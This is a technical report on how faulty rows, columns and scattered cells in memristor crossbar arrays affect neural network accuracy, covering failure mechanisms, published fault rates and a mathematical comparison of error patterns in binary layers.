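# Faulty Rows and Columns in Crossbar Arrays Compared with Random Bit-Flips as Causes of Accuracy Loss in Neural Networks

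## How a crossbar array computes a layer of a neural network

A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a small programmable memory cell at each crossing of a row and a column. It can serve as ordinary memory, but it can also calculate. When the cells hold the weights of a neural network (the numbers it learned in training), the array multiplies an input by all of those weights at once, without moving them. A conventional processor must first fetch the weights from a separate memory. *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy of memory access in AI processing at more than five times that of the arithmetic.

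Individual cells can fail at scattered positions, or a whole row or column can fail and disable every cell on it. The same number of faulty cells can reduce the network's accuracy by very different amounts in these two cases because of the roles of rows and columns in the calculation.

### A layer as a matrix of weights

A neural network passes data through a series of layers. In each layer, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, the weights of a layer with three inputs and two outputs form a matrix with three rows, one for each input, and two columns, one for each output.

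| Input | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **4** |

Output 1 is 2×1 + 1×(−2) + 3×2 = 6, and output 2 is 2×(−1) + 1×3 + 3×1 = 4. The network then applies a non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, use the same arithmetic but apply one small set of weights at many positions in the image.

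Each row of this matrix holds the weights from one input to all of the outputs, and each column holds the weights from all of the inputs to one output.

### The same sums as electric currents

An analog crossbar stores each weight as the conductance (the inverse of electrical resistance) of a cell. The cell is often a memristor, a device that keeps its resistance until a voltage pulse changes it. *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which the inputs are voltages on the horizontal lines and the results are currents on the vertical lines.

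Two laws of circuit theory do the arithmetic. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage on its row times its conductance, which gives the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one wire add up, which gives the sum. With $V_i$ for the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ for the conductance where row $i$ meets column $j$, the current at the foot of column $j$ is

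$$I_j = \sum_i V_i \, G_{ij}$$

Every column produces its sum at the same moment, so the time for one multiplication does not grow with the number of weights.

A conductance cannot be negative, and weights often are. The common remedy is a differential pair: two cells on neighbouring columns, one for the positive part of the weight and one for the negative part, as *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) sets it out. In the scheme of *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), amplifiers turn the two column currents into voltages and subtract one from the other. The small layer above then needs three rows and four columns. Let 0.1 volt stand for one unit of input and 10 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) for one unit of weight:

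| Row voltage | Output 1, plus | Output 1, minus | Output 2, plus | Output 2, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 V | 10 µS | 0 | 0 | 10 µS |
| 0.1 V | 0 | 20 µS | 30 µS | 0 |
| 0.3 V | 20 µS | 0 | 10 µS | 0 |
| **Column current** | **8 µA** | **2 µA** | **6 µA** | **2 µA** |

The differences are 6 and 4 microamperes, the same 6 and 4 as before.

Real cells never have zero conductance. In the resistive memory that Read and colleagues simulate, a cell has a resistance of 40 kilohms when off and 3 kilohms when on, so an off cell still passes about a thirteenth of the current of an on cell. In a differential pair, this leak largely cancels because it flows into both columns.

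Because the rest of the chip is usually digital, converters turn the input numbers into row voltages and the column currents back into numbers. Arrays stay small because noise builds up on long lines and the converters must still distinguish neighbouring current levels. Read and colleagues give 32×32 to 256×256 cells as the typical range. A larger layer spreads over several arrays, or tiles, and the chip adds up their partial sums.

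### Logic gates instead of currents

Converting currents back into numbers can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as the "ADC wall", after the analog-to-digital converter. Logic-in-memory avoids the converters. Each cell has either high or low resistance, standing for 0 and 1, and the cells perform logic operations among themselves.

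This suits binary neural networks, whose weights and most activations (the values that pass between layers) are only +1 or −1. Such networks are compact but less accurate. *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues, 2023) lists nine that classify between 36.3% and 65.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On easy tasks such as reading handwritten digits, binary networks lose little accuracy.

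When inputs and weights can only be +1 or −1, the product of an input and a weight is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, this is the XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two input bits agree. Suppose the inputs are +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the weights are +1, +1, +1, −1, −1. The pairs agree in the first, third and fifth places, so XNOR gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The weighted sum is twice the number of ones minus the number of inputs, here 2×3 − 5 = +1. One wrong XNOR result shifts this sum by 2, which in the example can turn +1 into −1.

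A gate needs several cells and several steps. Staudigl, Sturm and colleagues (2022) describe the principle in *X-Fault*. The two operands are stored in two columns, and the resistances of their cells modulate an applied voltage, which switches an output cell in a third column. They compare two families of such gates, IMPLY and MAGIC, and in both an XNOR takes four memristors and six clock cycles. They assume that ordinary digital circuits beside the array do the counting. This approach is slower and less dense than an analog array, but it needs no converters and tolerates small deviations better because the circuit only has to distinguish two states.

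### The hardware in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, crossbar computing was moving from research chips towards first products. By October, TetraMem had sent the design of its MLX300 chip to manufacture (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). The chip stores up to 64 million four-bit weights in resistive memory and targets audio, vision and small language models. TetraMem expected to begin sampling its earlier 22-nanometre chips in the second half of 2026. Shilov (2026) judged in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* that an experimental chip by SK hynix, TetraMem and the University of Southern California showed promising energy efficiency but not its full potential. In November, Weebit Nano, a maker of resistive memory, demonstrated a board for AI researchers (Turudic, 2026, *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*).

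Reliability remains one of the main obstacles. The problems Ulmann and colleagues name are variation between devices, drift in resistance over time, noise, and the limited number of times a cell can be rewritten. Because devices vary, the weights stored in a chip differ slightly from the intended ones, and a network needs at least some further training on the specific chip that will run it. These deviations slightly affect nearly every cell, whereas a fault makes particular cells or results plainly wrong.

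### Kinds of fault

A bit-flip changes a bit to the opposite value, often only temporarily. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a weight whose stored pattern changes from 0101 to 1101. In plain binary, this changes the value from 5 to 13, whereas flipping the last bit would have changed it to 4. The damage from a flip in an ordinary network therefore depends on which bit flips. In a binary network, each weight has only one bit, so a flip always reverses its sign.

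A stuck cell keeps the same conductance, high if it is stuck on and low if it is stuck off, whatever the chip tries to write to it. Manufacturing defects can cause this, and so can wear at the end of a memory's life. Read and colleagues take 1.75% of cells stuck on and 9.0% stuck off as realistic limits in resistive memory fabrication, so stuck-off cells are much more common in that technology.

A dynamic fault causes errors only intermittently. In FLIM, the simulator Staudigl and colleagues built for their 2023 study, it makes every n-th XNOR operation return a wrong result.

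Many faults are masked, meaning that they do no harm because the faulty value happens to equal the intended one. In the worked example, six of the twelve cells are already at the lowest conductance, so a stuck-off fault in any of them changes nothing. The same is true of any weight matrix stored this way, because one cell of each pair is always at the lowest conductance. A bit-flip cannot be masked in this way in the cell or result it strikes, because the flipped value always differs from the correct one.

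Logic gates also mask some faults. In *X-Fault*, Staudigl and colleagues tested each gate with every combination of inputs and starting states. With stuck cells, the IMPLY version of XNOR still gave the right output in 56% of cases.

The injection rate is the share of cells or results that an experiment makes faulty. *X-Fault* applies the rate to single memristors and FLIM applies it to XNOR results, so a rate of 5% does not describe the same hardware in the two studies. If 5% of memristors fail independently, about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) of the four-memristor gates contain at least one faulty device, though some of those gates will still give the right answer.

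### Scattered faults and structured faults

An array of eight rows and eight columns might have eight faulty cells out of 64. If the faults are scattered at unrelated positions, those in rows 1 to 8 could lie in columns 4, 7, 1, 5, 8, 2, 6 and 3 respectively. Each row and each column then has one faulty cell, so every output still receives seven of its eight contributions intact.

If all eight faulty cells are in column 5, the injection rate is still 12.5%, but that column has no working cells and the other seven columns have no faults. This is a structured fault, the failure of a whole row or column or of several neighbouring ones. If the eight faulty cells fill a row instead, every output loses the contribution from the same input.

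Chance alone hardly ever produces a structured fault. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight cells out of 64, and only eight of those choices fill a column, so the odds are about one in 553 million. A typical random draw is also less evenly spread than the one described above. On average, it misses two or three columns and puts two or more bad cells in some of the others.

### Measuring the damage by fault injection

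Researchers usually simulate faults instead of waiting for real chips to fail. In a fault-injection experiment, they measure a trained network's accuracy, simulate faults of a given type and rate in either the stored weights or the results of the computation, and measure the accuracy again on the same test data. Because the result depends on where the faults land, they repeat the run with new random positions and average the results. Staudigl and colleagues made 20 runs for each setting in *X-Fault* and 100 in the later FLIM experiments.

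Experiments usually draw fault positions independently. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) gives each eligible element the same independent chance of a bit error. *TreeFI* (2026) assumes a single independent bit error at a time and explicitly does not address how realistic that is. NeuroSim V1.5 also places stuck cells and other device variations independently, although Read and colleagues note that users can adapt the code to supply spatially correlated defects. Given the odds above, such experiments measure almost only scattered faults, even when averaged over many runs, so they reveal little about how faulty rows and columns compare with single faulty cells.

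To find out what a dead column does, an experimenter has to introduce one deliberately, which FLIM allows. Its program creates a map of the XNOR results with a 1 at every faulty position. Staudigl and colleagues call this map a fault mask, a term unrelated to masked faults. The program can set random entries to 1 or fill whole rows and columns with 1s. Repetition matters less for a single failed line, since an array of eight columns has only eight possible column failures and an experimenter can test them all.

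## How a whole row or column fails, and which weights it takes with it

A single cell usually fails because of a problem in its own oxide film, while a whole row or column usually fails because of a break, a short or a defective circuit that all its cells depend on.

### Faults that begin in one cell

A resistive memory cell is a thin oxide film between two electrodes, and a fresh cell hardly conducts. In a step called forming, the manufacturer applies a high voltage once, which breaks the film down in a controlled way and leaves a fine conducting filament. Later pulses cut the filament (a RESET, which gives high resistance) or reconnect it (a SET, which gives low resistance).

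Forming can go wrong in two ways, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hardware and software co-optimization for the initialization failure*. The voltage a cell needs to form depends on the thickness and area of its film. Some cells need more than the circuit can supply, so they never form and their conductance stays near zero. In other cells the filament grows too thick for a RESET pulse to cut, and the cell stays highly conductive. A filament can form in less than a nanosecond, which makes it hard to switch the voltage off in time. Designers therefore put a transistor in series with the cell to limit the current, but stray capacitance still lets a brief surge through.

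Cells that survive forming can fail later. *Locally rewritable codes for resistive memories* (2016) links cells stuck at low resistance to a widening of the filament, and cells stuck at high resistance to RESET pulses that go too far. Either process reinforces itself and soon makes the fault permanent. Conductance can also drift over time, typically upwards, according to *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023). The cells it treats as stuck at high resistance vary in conductance, so its simulation draws their values at random between 10 and 100 microsiemens.

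*A New Failure Mode with Respect to Write/Read Disturb in Resistive Memory* reports that the voltage stress of writing one cell can also change the resistance of others. This happens much sooner after many cycles of use, although the cells' electrical characteristics look almost unchanged, so a quality test can easily miss the weak ones. Repeated reading also degrades cells gradually, a fault that Xun (2025) studies in *Advanced Testing and Reliability Enhancements for RRAMs*. The cells most exposed to a write voltage are those that share a row or column with the target, so write-disturbance errors tend to fall along the lines that the chip writes most often.

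### Faults that disable a line

Crossbar wires are made by ordinary chip manufacturing and can have the same defects as other chip wiring. *Review of Manufacturing Process Defects and Their Effects on Memristive Devices* (Bolzani Poehls, Fieback and colleagues, 2021) lists broken or misshapen metal lines, cracked or missing vias (the vertical connections between layers) and dust between layers. Rough line edges and misaligned patterns can join wires that should be separate. *Reliability-Driven Memristive Crossbar Design in Neuromorphic Computing Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds voids and pinholes in the metal electrodes.

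A break in a row leaves every cell beyond it without an input voltage. If the break is next to the driver, the circuit that puts the voltage on the row, the whole row fails. If it comes after column 100 of 256, the row loses 156 cells and keeps 100. The lost cells may have no defects, but they carry no current, so they test as stuck off. A broken column loses the cells that the break cuts off from its amplifier.

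Xun simulated such defects in a circuit model of a memory array with its write drivers and sense amplifiers, using resistors to represent opens, shorts and bridges. Some defects caused faults in several cells at once, and others in a single cell.

The circuits at the edge of the array can fail too. A driver stuck at zero volts has the same effect as a broken row, and a driver stuck at full voltage feeds the largest possible input into every output of the array, regardless of the data. The sense amplifiers, which read the currents, and the converters are at the foot of the columns. *Variability-aware Memristive Crossbars* (2022) lists offset, gain and linearity errors among the common faults of these converters. An offset adds the same amount to every result from the converter, and a gain error multiplies every result by the same factor.

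Occasionally one cell can disable a whole column. Kim and colleagues consider an over-formed cell with a resistance of 2 kilohms in an array where a normal cell never goes below 100 kilohms. At the same voltage, the bad cell passes fifty times the largest normal current, which may be more than the circuit at the foot of the column can measure. Suppose the column has 256 cells that average a tenth of the normal maximum conductance, and all rows carry the same voltage. The healthy cells together pass about as much current as 26 cells at that maximum, so the bad cell roughly triples the total. This happens only when the bad cell's row carries an input, so the column's output may be correct for some images and wrong for others.

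The series transistor that limits the forming current also limits the current through an over-formed cell. If the transistor's conductance equals a normal cell's maximum conductance, the over-formed cell passes about twice the normal maximum current instead of fifty times, but the range between the on and off states is narrower. Passive crossbars, which have no transistors, lack this protection.

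Some faults damage a region of the array, an intermediate case between a single cell and a whole line. In *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction*, Sawal and Wong (2024) name uneven etching of contact openings during manufacture as a cause. They also mention radiation, which can damage cells, wires and contacts in devices that work in harsh environments.

### What chip tests have counted

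The most direct evidence that line defects occur in resistive memory comes from *RRAM defect modeling and failure analysis based on march test* (Chen, Shih and colleagues, 2015), which reports tests of a 4-megabit hafnium-oxide chip. A march test writes and reads every cell in a fixed address order to reveal bad cells and disturbed neighbours. Chen and colleagues extended a standard march test to cover two faults specific to resistive memory, over-forming and a disturbance linked to reading a stored 1, and devised a "squeeze-search" method to identify over-formed cells. They found both faults in the chip, along with characteristic failure patterns that they traced to multiple shorts between bit-lines. This was a first-cut memory chip rather than a neural-network accelerator, so the result is evidence that such shorts happen, but not of how often they happen in a mature process.

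The most quoted rates for stuck cells, 9.04% stuck at high resistance and 1.75% stuck at low resistance, come from the same line of work. *Reliability-Driven Neural Network Training for Memristive Crossbar-Based Neuromorphic Computing Systems* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites it for both figures. *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* (Jeon, Yeon and colleagues, 2025) repeats them and adds that other studies put the share of stuck cells as high as 11%. High resistance means low conductance, so 9.04% is the stuck-off rate and 1.75% the stuck-on rate, in agreement with the limits that Read and colleagues use in NeuroSim.

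Papers use the labels SA0 ("stuck at zero") and SA1 in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues use SA0 for low resistance and SA1 for high resistance. *Weight Transformations in Bit-Sliced Crossbar Arrays for Fault Tolerant Computing-in-Memory* (Malhotra and Gupta, 2025) and *Training-Free Stuck-At Fault Mitigation for ReRAM-Based Deep Learning Accelerators* (Quan, Fouda and colleagues, 2022) use SA0 for high resistance and SA1 for low. Copying "1.75% SA0" into a simulator that uses the other convention swaps the two fault rates.

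That mistake could greatly change a result. Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerance Mapping of Spiking Neural Networks to RRAM-based Neuromorphic Hardware*, injected each kind of fault into a small spiking network, which passes on short pulses instead of continuous values. The network recognised handwritten digits with 92.86% accuracy before the faults were added. Accuracy fell to 66.90% with 0.8% of cells stuck on, but only to 91.18% with 10% stuck off.

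None of these figures is a failure rate for whole rows or columns. Wang and colleagues name broken word lines, along with open switches, as a cause of the 9.04%, so the figure mixes scattered faulty cells with cells that are unreachable because their row has failed. In a tile of 256 by 256 cells, 9.04% could mean about 5,900 scattered cells, 23 broken rows, or a mix of the two. An experiment that places faults in 9.04% of cells at random assumes, without evidence, that none of them come from broken rows.

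The papers on fault tolerance do not give the missing number either. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* includes a probability of column failure in its yield calculation, but only as a symbol. Tung, Joardar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Task Remapping for Reliable CNN Training on ReRAM Crossbars*, assume that the circuits around the array have no faults, because the manufacturing process is mature and chips are thoroughly tested before use. This is reasonable for a study of cells, but it excludes one of the main ways a line can fail. More generally, Bolzani Poehls and colleagues note that researchers have little access to real data from the step-by-step inspection of manufactured devices.

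Even a low line-failure rate would matter. If each of the 512 lines of a 256 by 256 tile failed independently with a probability of one in a thousand, 40% of tiles would have at least one dead line. The average tile would lose only 0.2% of its cells this way, which is small compared with a total of 10.8% stuck cells.

### Faults that cluster

Tung and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of faulty cells lie clustered in one area after fabrication, which they attribute to an unstable power supply during forming. In their simulations, 20% of crossbars therefore start with between 0.4% and 1% of cells faulty, and the other 80% with less than 0.4%. They consider initial rates above 1% unrealistic, since the manufacturer would test such a chip and discard it. The 10.8% from the early test chip is more than ten times that limit. Wear during training makes the faults more uneven, because the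 chip rewrites some crossbars more often than others.

Other researchers assume that stuck cells are spread uniformly across the array. Xiong and colleagues state that earlier work usually finds this distribution, and they scatter 0.1% stuck-on and 0.4% stuck-off cells accordingly. *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) also draws positions uniformly. By default, it uses equal numbers of stuck-on and stuck-off cells, which is far from the ratio in the chip data.

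Wire resistance can also make errors uneven across an array, even when no part is broken. Voltage drops along a thin wire, and the drop grows as wires get narrower. In simulations in *Write and Read Channel Models for 1S1R Crossbar Resistive Memory* (Chen and Dolecek, 2019), wire resistance made the bit error rate vary strongly with position in the array.

Clustering puts more faults in the same rows and columns than independent draws would, but it doesn't show that whole lines are dead. If 256 faulty cells form a 16 by 16 patch, each of the 16 columns it covers loses 16 cells, whereas the same number scattered over the tile would average one per column.

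### From lines to neurons and filters

In a fully connected layer, where every input has a weight to every output, each row belongs to one input and each column to one output. The small layer worked out earlier has inputs 2, 1 and 3 and outputs 6 and 4. If the row of the third input breaks, the outputs become 0 and 1. Both are wrong, though each still responds to the other two inputs. If both columns of the first output fail instead, the outputs are 0 and 4, so the first output is lost but the second is still exact.

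Some rows matter more than others, because some inputs are nearly always zero. Xiong and colleagues sorted the neurons that feed the weights of their digit network by how often they fire, divided them into ten groups, each corresponding to a set of rows, and set the weights of one group at a time to the maximum value. Faults in any one of the three most active groups cut accuracy to between 27% and 39%, while faults in any one of the four least active left it between 91% and 93%. A failed row that carries input from a blank corner of the picture may therefore have no effect on accuracy.

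In a convolutional layer, each filter, the small set of weights applied across the whole image, produces one feature map. In the usual layout, the chip unrolls each filter into one column, so a layer with 28 input channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels needs 3×3×28 = 252 rows. The same cells process every image position, each with a new set of 252 voltages, so a dead column removes the entire feature map. A dead row does less damage. Each input channel occupies nine rows, one for each pixel of the window, so a dead row removes one of that channel's nine weights from every filter. The layer loses the whole input channel only if all nine rows fail.

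### When one column of a pair fails

Each signed weight needs two cells, so a column failure often removes only half of each affected weight. In the earlier example, the plus column of the first output carries 8 microamperes and the minus column carries 2, so the output should be 6. It becomes 8 if the minus column stops carrying current and −2 if the plus column does.

Suppose the inputs are never negative, for example because the previous layer replaces negative values with zero, and the same function follows the faulty layer. If the plus column is dead, the sum can never be positive, so the neuron always outputs zero. If the minus column is dead, the neuron loses its negative contributions. Its sum is then always at least as large as it should be, and the neuron may be active when it should output zero.

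The shorts between bit-lines on the 4-megabit chip would have similar effects in an array used for calculation. Suppose two shorted columns mix their currents and each amplifier receives half the total. If the short joins the plus and minus columns of the first output, which carry 8 and 2 microamperes, each amplifier receives 5 and the output is zero instead of 6, although every cell works. If the short instead joins that minus column to the neighbouring plus column of the second output, which carries 6 microamperes, each amplifier receives 4. The first output then falls from 6 to 4 and the second from 4 to 2.

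Sawal and Wong point out that equal faults in both cells of a pair cancel, as does the leak through off cells. A dead row that runs through both columns of every pair therefore sets its weights to zero. But if the positive and negative parts occupy separate arrays, an arrangement Jeon and colleagues describe, a row that breaks in the positive array leaves its negative weights working, and every output in that array comes out too low whenever the input is active.

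*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* argues that storing each weight as the difference between two cells gives strong protection. If one cell sticks, the chip can reprogram the other to restore the difference, so a weight is lost only when both fail, and a fault probability of $p$ becomes $p^2$. With 10.8% of cells stuck, that would be about 1.2% of weights. However, if the plus cell is stuck off, the difference can never rise above zero, so reprogramming the minus cell cannot restore a positive weight. The $p^2$ estimate also assumes that the two cells fail independently, but a broken row disables both at once.

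Some designs save space by replacing the second cell of every pair with one shared reference column. In the version Kim and colleagues analyse, each cell stores a value from 0 to 2, and the chip subtracts a reference cell worth 1 to give a weight from -1 to 1. If the reference cell in one row fails to form, the chip subtracts nothing there, and every weight on the row is too high by 1, half the full range. Because one bad cell can affect a whole row in this way, Kim and colleagues prefer a pair of cells for each weight.

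### A tile with four columns per weight

A memory cell can rarely store a full weight. In an example from Malhotra and Gupta, an 8-bit weight takes up four two-bit cells side by side. Each cell stores a digit from 0 to 3, and circuits at the edge of the array multiply the four column results by 64, 16, 4 and 1 before adding them.

A tile of 256 by 256 cells then holds 64 groups of four columns, which store 256×64 = 16,384 weights connecting 256 inputs to 64 outputs. This example assumes the tile is the positive array of a pair, so its values run from 0 to 255. Each failure in the table below makes 256 cells read as zero.

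| Failure | Weights with a cell there | Outputs affected | Most that one weight can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 64 (all four digits) | 64 | 255 |
| One column of 64s | 256 (one digit) | 1 | 192 |
| One column of 16s | 256 (one digit) | 1 | 48 |
| One column of 4s | 256 (one digit) | 1 | 12 |
| One column of 1s | 256 (one digit) | 1 | 3 |
| 256 scattered cells | about 254 (nearly always one digit) | about 63 | 3 to 192, by digit |

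A dead column here removes one digit from every weight of an output, and the importance of that digit varies by a factor of 64 between neighbouring columns. The whole output is lost only if all four columns of the group fail.

The actual loss also depends on the stored values. Jeon and colleagues use the weight 52, whose digits are 0, 3, 1 and 0. A dead 64s column does not change it, because that digit is already zero. A dead 16s column turns 52 into 4, and a dead 4s column turns it into 48. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, so many have a top digit of zero. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 64, about one in six cells in the top column holds a nonzero digit.

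Stuck-on cells can corrupt small weights too. In the example from Jeon and colleagues, the cell for the 64s sticks on and the cell for the 4s sticks off, which turns 52 into 3×64 + 3×16 = 240. A whole column of 64s stuck on would add 192 to every weight whose top digit should be zero.

The way a chip stores negative numbers can reverse this pattern. Malhotra and Gupta store one bit per cell in two's complement, the standard computer format for signed integers, in which the top bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128. The weight −3 is 11111101. If the column of top bits goes dead and reads as 0, the weight becomes 01111101, which is 125. Every negative weight of that output rises by 128, however close to zero it was. Their layout also places each bit position in a separate array, so a broken row in one array removes only one bit from each weight of that input.

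In a large layer, a line fault affects an even smaller share of an input's or output's weights. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 256 outputs needs 16 tiles for its positive part, four down and four across, and the chip adds up their partial sums. A dead row in one tile cuts an input off from only 64 of the 256 outputs, and a dead column damages one digit in only 256 of an output's 1,024 weights.

Converters are large, so several columns often take turns using one. If a converter serving eight neighbouring columns fails, the tile loses all four digits of two outputs, which are the results from 2,048 cells, even if no cell in the tile is defective.

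## Why the same number of faulty cells does different damage

A weight's row determines which input it multiplies, and its column determines which output it contributes to. Flipping 4,000 weights in a layer therefore has different effects depending on whether they are scattered, fill ten columns, or fill ten rows. The difference is clearest in binary networks because every flipped weight is wrong by the same amount.

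The calculations below are original to this report and build on published results about random sums and random matrices. They assume a large layer in which the products of inputs and weights behave like independent coin tosses. Trained networks only partly meet this assumption.

### Scattered flips

Take a binary layer with $N$ inputs $x_i$ and $M$ outputs, in which every input and weight is +1 or −1. Output $j$ depends on the sum

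$$z_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \, w_{ij}$$

and is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. With random terms, the sum is usually within about $\sqrt{N}$ of zero, or about 20 for 400 inputs.

A flipped weight changes one term from +1 to −1 or back, which moves the sum by 2. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* that a flipped input bit does the same to its term, and they prove how many flips an output can always withstand. A sum of 40 needs at least 20 flips to change sign, and all 20 must hit +1 terms.

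Suppose each weight flips independently with probability $p$. Each term then keeps its sign with probability $1-p$, so on average it retains $1-2p$ of its value. The faulty sum $z'_j$ has a correlation of $1-2p$ with the correct one. For large $N$, both sums follow a bell curve, and Sheppard's formula gives the probability that two such quantities with correlation $\rho$ have different signs:

$$P(\text{signs differ}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

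*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. The two quantities are the projections of one random vector onto two directions, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between those directions. The signs differ when the line at right angles to the random vector falls between the two directions, and the chance of this is the angle divided by $\pi$. With $\rho = 1-2p$, the share of changed outputs is

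$$\frac{\arccos(1-2p)}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

For small $p$ this is close to $0.64\sqrt{p}$, so the damage rises steeply at first. Flipping 2.5% of the weights changes the sign of 10.1% of the outputs. In a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, that is 4,000 of the 160,000 weights and about 40 of the 400 signs. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) derives the same limit for majority votes with randomly flipped ballots and gives the approximation an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

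### Flipped columns

Ten flipped columns also contain 4,000 weights. In each column, every term changes sign, so $z_j$ becomes $-z_j$ and the output reverses. The other 390 outputs are unaffected. Ten outputs change sign instead of 40, and they are the same ten for every input.

Scattered flips mostly change outputs whose sums were close to zero, but a flipped column reverses its output no matter how large the sum was. The table gives the chance that an output changes, for several sizes of the correct sum. A faulty sum of exactly zero counts as half a change.

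| Size of the correct sum | 2.5% of weights flipped at random | 10 of 400 columns flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6% | 2.5% |
| 20 | about 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 40 | less than 0.001% | 2.5% |

The two risks are equal when the sum is about 13. In a random layer, about half of the outputs have sums closer to zero than that, and about 98% of the sign changes from scattered flips occur in those outputs.

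### Flipped rows

Ten flipped rows put exactly ten wrong terms into every column, while scattered flips put about ten into each, so the average effect on an output is nearly the same. For ten flipped rows, an exact count that treats a sum of zero as positive gives 39.4 changed signs, and the formula gives 40.4.

The cause is different, however. For every output $j$,

$$x_i \,(-w_{ij}) = (-x_i)\, w_{ij}$$

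so flipping a row is the same as feeding the layer the wrong value for one input. With ten flipped rows, the array calculates correctly with ten inputs reversed.

The arrangement of faulty cells matters when a network has redundant neurons. Suppose three outputs have identical weights and a correct sum of 10, and the next layer effectively takes a majority vote. Scattered flips affect the three columns independently, each with a 6% chance of changing the output, so the vote fails about 1.2% of the time. Row flips give all three the same wrong sum, so the vote fails about 6% of the time, as often as a single output would. With ten flipped columns out of 400, the vote fails only if at least two of the three are among them, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

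### The same total error, concentrated differently

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error of a binary sum when weights flip independently. For inputs of +1 and −1 it is

$$E[(z'-z)^2] = 4p(1-p)\,N + 4p^2 z^2$$

They note that failed word lines fall outside this formula because the flips are then no longer independent, which adds covariance terms.

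For flipped columns, these terms are easy to work out. All the weights in a column flip together or not at all. If each column has probability $p$ of failing, the error is $-2z$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, which gives

$$E[(z'-z)^2] = 4p\,z^2 = 4p(1-p)\,z^2 + 4p^2 z^2$$

The two expressions differ only in that $z^2$ replaces $N$, so they are equal when the sum has its typical random size, $\sqrt{N}$. Column faults cause more squared error than scattered faults when the sum is larger than this, and less when it is smaller.

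For random inputs, the squared error in the 400 by 400 layer therefore averages 40 per output in both cases. The total squared error in the weight matrix is also the same, because 4,000 weights are each wrong by 2, giving 4,000 × 2² = 16,000. Scattered faults spread the error over all 400 outputs, while ten flipped columns concentrate it in ten outputs.

The spectral norm of the matrix of weight errors measures the difference in concentration. It is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input vector. For a random symmetric matrix with $n$ rows whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, *Random Discrete Matrices* gives a norm of about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and the same leading term holds for a square random matrix that is not symmetric. With scattered flips, the entries have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{4p} = 0.316$, so the norm is about $2 \times 0.316 \times 20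 = 12.6$.

Ten flipped columns form a 400 by 10 block of errors, each +2 or −2. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) explains that the norm of a random rectangular matrix grows with the sum of the square roots of its two dimensions. Here the norm is about $2(\sqrt{400}+\sqrt{10}) = 46$. Ten flipped rows give the same figure because their errors form a 10 by 400 block.

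The 12.6 is a first approximation and probably a little low. When few entries of a matrix are nonzero, the bound in *Sharp nonasymptotic bounds on the norm of random matrices with independent entries* (2014) has an extra term in $\sqrt{\log n}$. With only ten faults per column, this term is not negligible compared with the main one, because a column that happens to have many more than ten faults can raise the norm.

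For columns, the higher norm makes the errors largest for the inputs to which a neuron responds most strongly. An input that matches all 400 weights of a column gives a sum of 400. Ten scattered flips in that column reduce the sum to 380, while flipping all 400 weights changes it to −400.

The worst case of 46 for faulty rows cannot occur in a binary network. An input would have to concentrate its strength on the ten faulty rows, but binary input values all have the same magnitude. The output error vector therefore has a length of at most about 146, compared with a typical value of 126 for all three kinds of fault. This limit does not apply to an analog layer, where a few inputs may be large and the rest near zero.

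### Weights set to zero

A broken wire usually removes weights instead of reversing them. If a random share $p$ of the weights becomes zero, the faulty sum has a correlation of $\sqrt{1-p}$ with the correct one. Sheppard's formula then gives

$$\frac{\arccos\sqrt{1-p}}{\pi} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Scattered zeros change exactly half the share of signs that flipped weights change, or about 20 in the 400 by 400 layer. Ten dead rows again have about the same effect.

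A dead column sums to zero for every input, so its output is constant. If the correct output is +1 and −1 equally often, a constant output is wrong for about half the inputs. Ten dead columns therefore cause an average of five wrong signs, half as many as ten flipped columns. A dead cell changes its weight by 1, compared with 2 for a flipped cell, so the two norms also halve, to about 6.3 for scattered faults and 23 for lines.

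### A faulty row is a faulty neuron in the layer before

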